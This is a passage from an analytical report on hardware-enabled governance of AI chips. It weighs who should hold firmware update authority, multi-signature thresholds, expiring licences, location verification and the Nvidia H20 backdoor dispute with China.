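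Dalrymple's original flexHEG design tried to solve this with permanent restrictions on future rules. For example, no update could have made a chip report to an authority. Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could include such restrictions. Somebody would have to define a "backdoor" or "kill switch" precisely enough for a program to recognise one, and put that program in firmware that nobody could ever correct. The people with the power to set rules might also decline to limit themselves.

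### Four possible holders of the update authority

| Holder | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's owner | Nobody else can impose a rule | Outsiders can't rely on limits that the owner can remove |
| The manufacturer | It knows the chip and can fix flaws quickly | Its home government may be able to direct it |
| One government | It can act quickly and enforce its own laws | Foreign owners have little say |
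| A group of states | No member can impose a rule alone | Members may disagree, or combine against one another |

Weight protection and location checks can work even if the owner controls the module's firmware, as long as the owner can't change the part of the module that measures it. An owner could install firmware that leaks weights or misreports the chip's location, but attestation would reveal an unfamiliar version, and developers and landmark operators could refuse to trust it. Owner control would not work for operating licences and workload limits, because the owner could delete the rules.

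At present the manufacturer has the authority. Nvidia's GPUs run only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so every buyer already trusts the company to some extent. But the US government decides which chips Nvidia may export, and could probably pressure it to sign a particular update. A buyer in China may therefore see little difference between Nvidia having the authority and the US government having it.

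If one government holds the authority, it matters which one. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a chip that needs a licence from the country where its owner uses it. Such a licence would limit foreign control but give the local government power over its own companies and universities. It would also enforce US export controls poorly, because a government that tolerated smuggling could keep renewing the licences. If the United States signed the licences instead, it would gain power over foreign owners who can't vote in its elections.

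A group of states could prevent any one member from abusing the system. Some supporters also want the group's members to have leverage over each other. Aarne and Petrie discuss an arrangement in which each group of countries could disable much of the other groups' AI computing. They don't expect anyone to use this power regularly, but the threat would let countries that had fallen behind in AI negotiate for the leader to slow down or share its technology.

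### Three signatures out of five

How a shared authority works depends on how many signatures an update needs. For example, the United States, China, the European Union, India and a bloc of smaller states could each hold one key, and the module could accept any update with three valid signatures.

Any three of the five parties can impose a rule on the other two, but no smaller group can. Each party is missing from four of the ten possible groups of three. India, for example, could have to obey a rule signed by the United States, China and the European Union.

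Suppose one party has secretly discovered a flaw that frees its own chips from the rules, and it refuses to sign an urgent patch that the others want to install. The patch needs signatures from three of the other four parties, so it can still go ahead if one more party refuses, but not if two more do.

In general, if there are *n* keys and an update needs *k* signatures, then:

refusals needed to block an update = *n* − *k* + 1

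For five keys, this gives:

| Signatures required | Parties needed to impose a rule | Parties needed to block a patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The last two numbers in each row add up to six, so making rules harder to impose also makes patches easier to block. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, which in this example means requiring all five signatures. The party with the secret flaw could then block the patch alone and remain able to evade rules that its rivals would still have to follow.

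Countries could also hold different numbers of votes. Aarne and Petrie write that a state needs *n* − *k* votes to block a rule alone, but this is one vote too few. If a state has two of five votes and a rule needs three, the others can still pass it with their three votes.

Requiring fewer signatures for security patches than for new rules would help, but only if the module can distinguish between them. If two signatures were enough for anything labelled a patch, two states could hide a new rule in a patch.

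The power to change the approval process is even more dangerous. Three of the five parties could sign an update that deletes the other two's keys and reduces the requirement to two signatures. Any two of the three could then outvote the third. Requiring all five signatures for such changes would prevent this, but if one party lost its key, the others could never replace that key.

Petrie and colleagues mention one version of operating licences in which any one of several governments can license a chip, and another in which all or most of them must sign. With five governments and one signature required, a chip would stop only if all five refused, but one careless government could keep smuggled chips running. If all five signatures were required, any one government could stop anyone's chips.

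### What happens when the parties can't agree

Expiring firmware makes a disagreement more serious. If chips need a new update every three months and the five parties can't agree on one, all the chips lock. If each update requires three of the five signatures, three parties could threaten to lock everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a smaller number of parties extend the life of the existing firmware. If one signature is enough for an extension, all five parties would have to refuse to sign to shut down the system. But one party could publicly approve stricter rules while secretly extending the old firmware in its own data centres. The chips there couldn't detect that newer rules existed.

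Attestation would reveal the old firmware on any chip the party let others check, but the party could claim that it had lost the rest in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each signing key in a module that numbers everything it signs, which could prevent two conflicting approvals. They leave the details to future research.

### Guaranteed rights to compute

A baseline ruleset, which lists work that the chip will always do, would limit the damage from an expired licence or update. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. It could allow any computation in a small cluster, or particular approved workloads, such as running a known model with its safeguards.

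This would protect some owners much more than others. Without a licence, a cloud company that mainly ran approved models could carry on almost as usual, so the authority would have little power over it, but a developer training a large new model would still have to stop.

Smugglers would have the same rights. If the baseline allowed clusters of 64 chips, a smuggler with 10,000 chips could run 156 full clusters. Each would be too small for the largest training runs, but together they could serve many customers. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a generous baseline would weaken the rules, while a very strict one would hardly protect anyone.

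The main drawback is that nobody can force an owner to install a correction. If the check on cluster size had a flaw, owners could exploit it for as long as their chips worked. Permanent approval of a model is also risky, since people may not discover how to misuse it until years later. Aarne and Petrie think that a baseline would be very hard to build into early versions.

A simpler protection is to let owners refuse all updates. Owners would then accept new rules only if they gained something, so the rules could only loosen over time. Petrie and colleagues think that a module without forced updates, used only for verification and perhaps voluntary commitments, comes closest to Dalrymple's original aims. But with such a module, no one could force a tighter limit after a dangerous discovery, and some owners would keep firmware with known flaws.

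### Promises that expire

Owners can place binding commitments on their own chips for a fixed period. These commitments give rivals some assurance about the future without giving a permanent authority control of the rules.

Suppose two companies each promise not to train a model above a certain size for 90 days. If they always renew with 30 days left, each gets at least 30 days' warning if the other doesn't renew. They also need a safe way to start, since neither wants to commit all its chips first. Petrie and colleagues suggest taking turns with small groups of chips. If each company has 100,000 chips and commits 10,000 at a time, the company that goes first risks only 10,000 before it sees whether the other has followed.

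The commitment needs a protected clock and a tamper-responsive enclosure. If the rule contains a mistake, the owner may be stuck with it until the period ends. The commitment doesn't cover chips outside the scheme, so the same developer could train the forbidden model on those. A government could also make the supposedly voluntary commitment a condition of chip sales, which would bring back the pressure the voluntary design was meant to avoid.

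### Keeping landmark servers from choosing between chips

Location restrictions give power to whoever runs the landmark servers. An operator that recognises a particular chip's requests can ignore them until the chip stops working.

Petrie and colleagues suggest making the requests anonymous. The chip would time the server's reply itself and sign only a statement that it is in an allowed area. The owner's exact location would stay private, and the server wouldn't know which chip had asked. Like any check that the chip times itself, this needs a protected clock. Petrie and colleagues also point out that the operator could refuse to answer anonymous requests. Even if it answered, the network address might reveal the data centre. Hiding the address behind another computer would add delay and make the chip appear farther away.

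Another option is to let chips use several states' servers. If a reply from any of three states is enough, no single state can stop a chip by switching off its servers. But one dishonest state could secretly move a server closer to smuggled chips so that they pass the check. Requiring replies from two of the three states would prevent that, but any two states could then stop a chip by acting together.

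### Public designs and separate tamper circuits

Publishing the module's design would let buyers look for hidden controls before buying chips, but they might not find them. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, even though outsiders could read both.

Buyers would also need to know that the factory had followed the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining one device in every 1,000. For an order of 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, that means examining 100 chips, which would cost $3 million if the tests destroy them. If 1,000 of the chips had a backdoor, there would be a 63% chance of examining at least one of them. If only 100 did, the chance would be about 10%. An attacker could put those 100 in one customer's order, so Aarne and Petrie also want to distribute chips to customers at random.

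Countries that don't trust one another could each supply a security processor, and the device would work only if the processors agreed. Aarne and Petrie expect this duplication to raise costs, for example from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's price. The second processor would prevent one side from secretly bypassing the rules. But a side that had hidden a flaw in its own processor could make the two disagree, which would lock the device.

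No published design settles who may sign a module's updates. Because updates can change the module's rules, an outsider could understand every circuit in it and still have no control over what the next rules will be.

The separate tamper circuit in the flexHEG design has a similar limit. Since only physical intrusion can trigger it, no authority could use it to destroy chips remotely, even chips it knew a smuggler had stolen. This protection is useful if the module only guards weights or verifies location, but much less so if the module also requires operating licences, because an authority can stop the chip by not renewing them.

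### China's questions and Nvidia's answer

Buyers worried about hidden controls before any law required such controls. In 2025, the United States lifted restrictions on sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia* reports that China's internet regulator then summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had a backdoor, and CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the regulator also demanded related documents. TRT World links the regulator's questions to American proposals for location tracking, which the regulator thought might give the United States access to secure systems.

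Nvidia denied this. Besides warning about hackers, it argued that such controls would destroy trust in American technology. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car. Nvidia supported software for monitoring and repairing chips, but only with the user's "knowledge and consent".

Consent seems to be the right test, but it doesn't match Nvidia's distinction between hardware and software, because a licence check added by firmware is software and the owner may still have no choice about it. Nvidia's tracking requirement for some foreign cloud providers also makes consent less clear. Those providers can refuse, but they may not feel free to if they depend on Nvidia's chips.

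It is hard to tell how much the suspicions hurt sales. In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow exports of the more powerful H200 to China, and TRT World reported that analysts doubted whether Beijing would let companies buy it. By August 2026, Nvidia said its revenue from selling chips to Chinese data centres was near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. US export limits could explain much of this, and China also has an interest in helping its own chipmakers. The regulator may have raised the backdoor question partly as a bargaining tactic.

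The episode shows that a manufacturer's denial may not reassure a suspicious government. A documented mechanism that somebody could activate later would presumably cause more concern.

China is an unusual customer, though, because US controls target it. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand are more relevant to whether ordinary buyers would accept the module, but their governments' views are unclear. The warnings that foreign buyers would worry about privacy come mainly from industry groups that represent American sellers. Buyers in Southeast Asia might dislike a location check but still prefer it to losing access to the chips. On 17 November 2026, the US Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to the region because Chinese companies had used data centres there.

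### Would verifiable chips reach more buyers?

Supporters reply that the module could give many countries more access to computing. Aarne and Petrie note that the United States has restricted exports to countries it doesn't consider dangerous, because it fears the chips will end up in China. Companies in those countries may want a way to prove they are following the rules. Petrie and colleagues expect secure, verifiable chips to make wider exports possible, including to places where the United States now considers the risk of theft or diversion too high.

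A buyer might accept this even without trusting the update authority. Suppose a Malaysian company can buy either 20,000 ordinary chips or 100,000 chips with the module. Even if there is a 50% chance that somebody will later disable all 100,000, the company would have 50,000 working chips on average, more than twice as many as without the module. A European company that can already buy 100,000 ordinary chips would gain nothing from the module and take on the same risk.

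Location verification alone might be enough for a buyer to obtain the extra chips. Operating licences could persuade the United States to export to still riskier places, since it could disable diverted chips. The buyer would then depend on the United States to keep using the chips it had already bought, as well as to get new ones.

The reply also depends on governments rewarding verification with more exports, and there is little sign of this so far. When Nvidia announced its tracking requirement in November 2026, CBS News reported that the same package limited the types and quantities of chips foreign countries could receive. Nvidia said these limits would change over time, so they may loosen once tracking proves reliable. Buyers would have more reason to accept the module if the US government said in advance how many more chips they could get in return.
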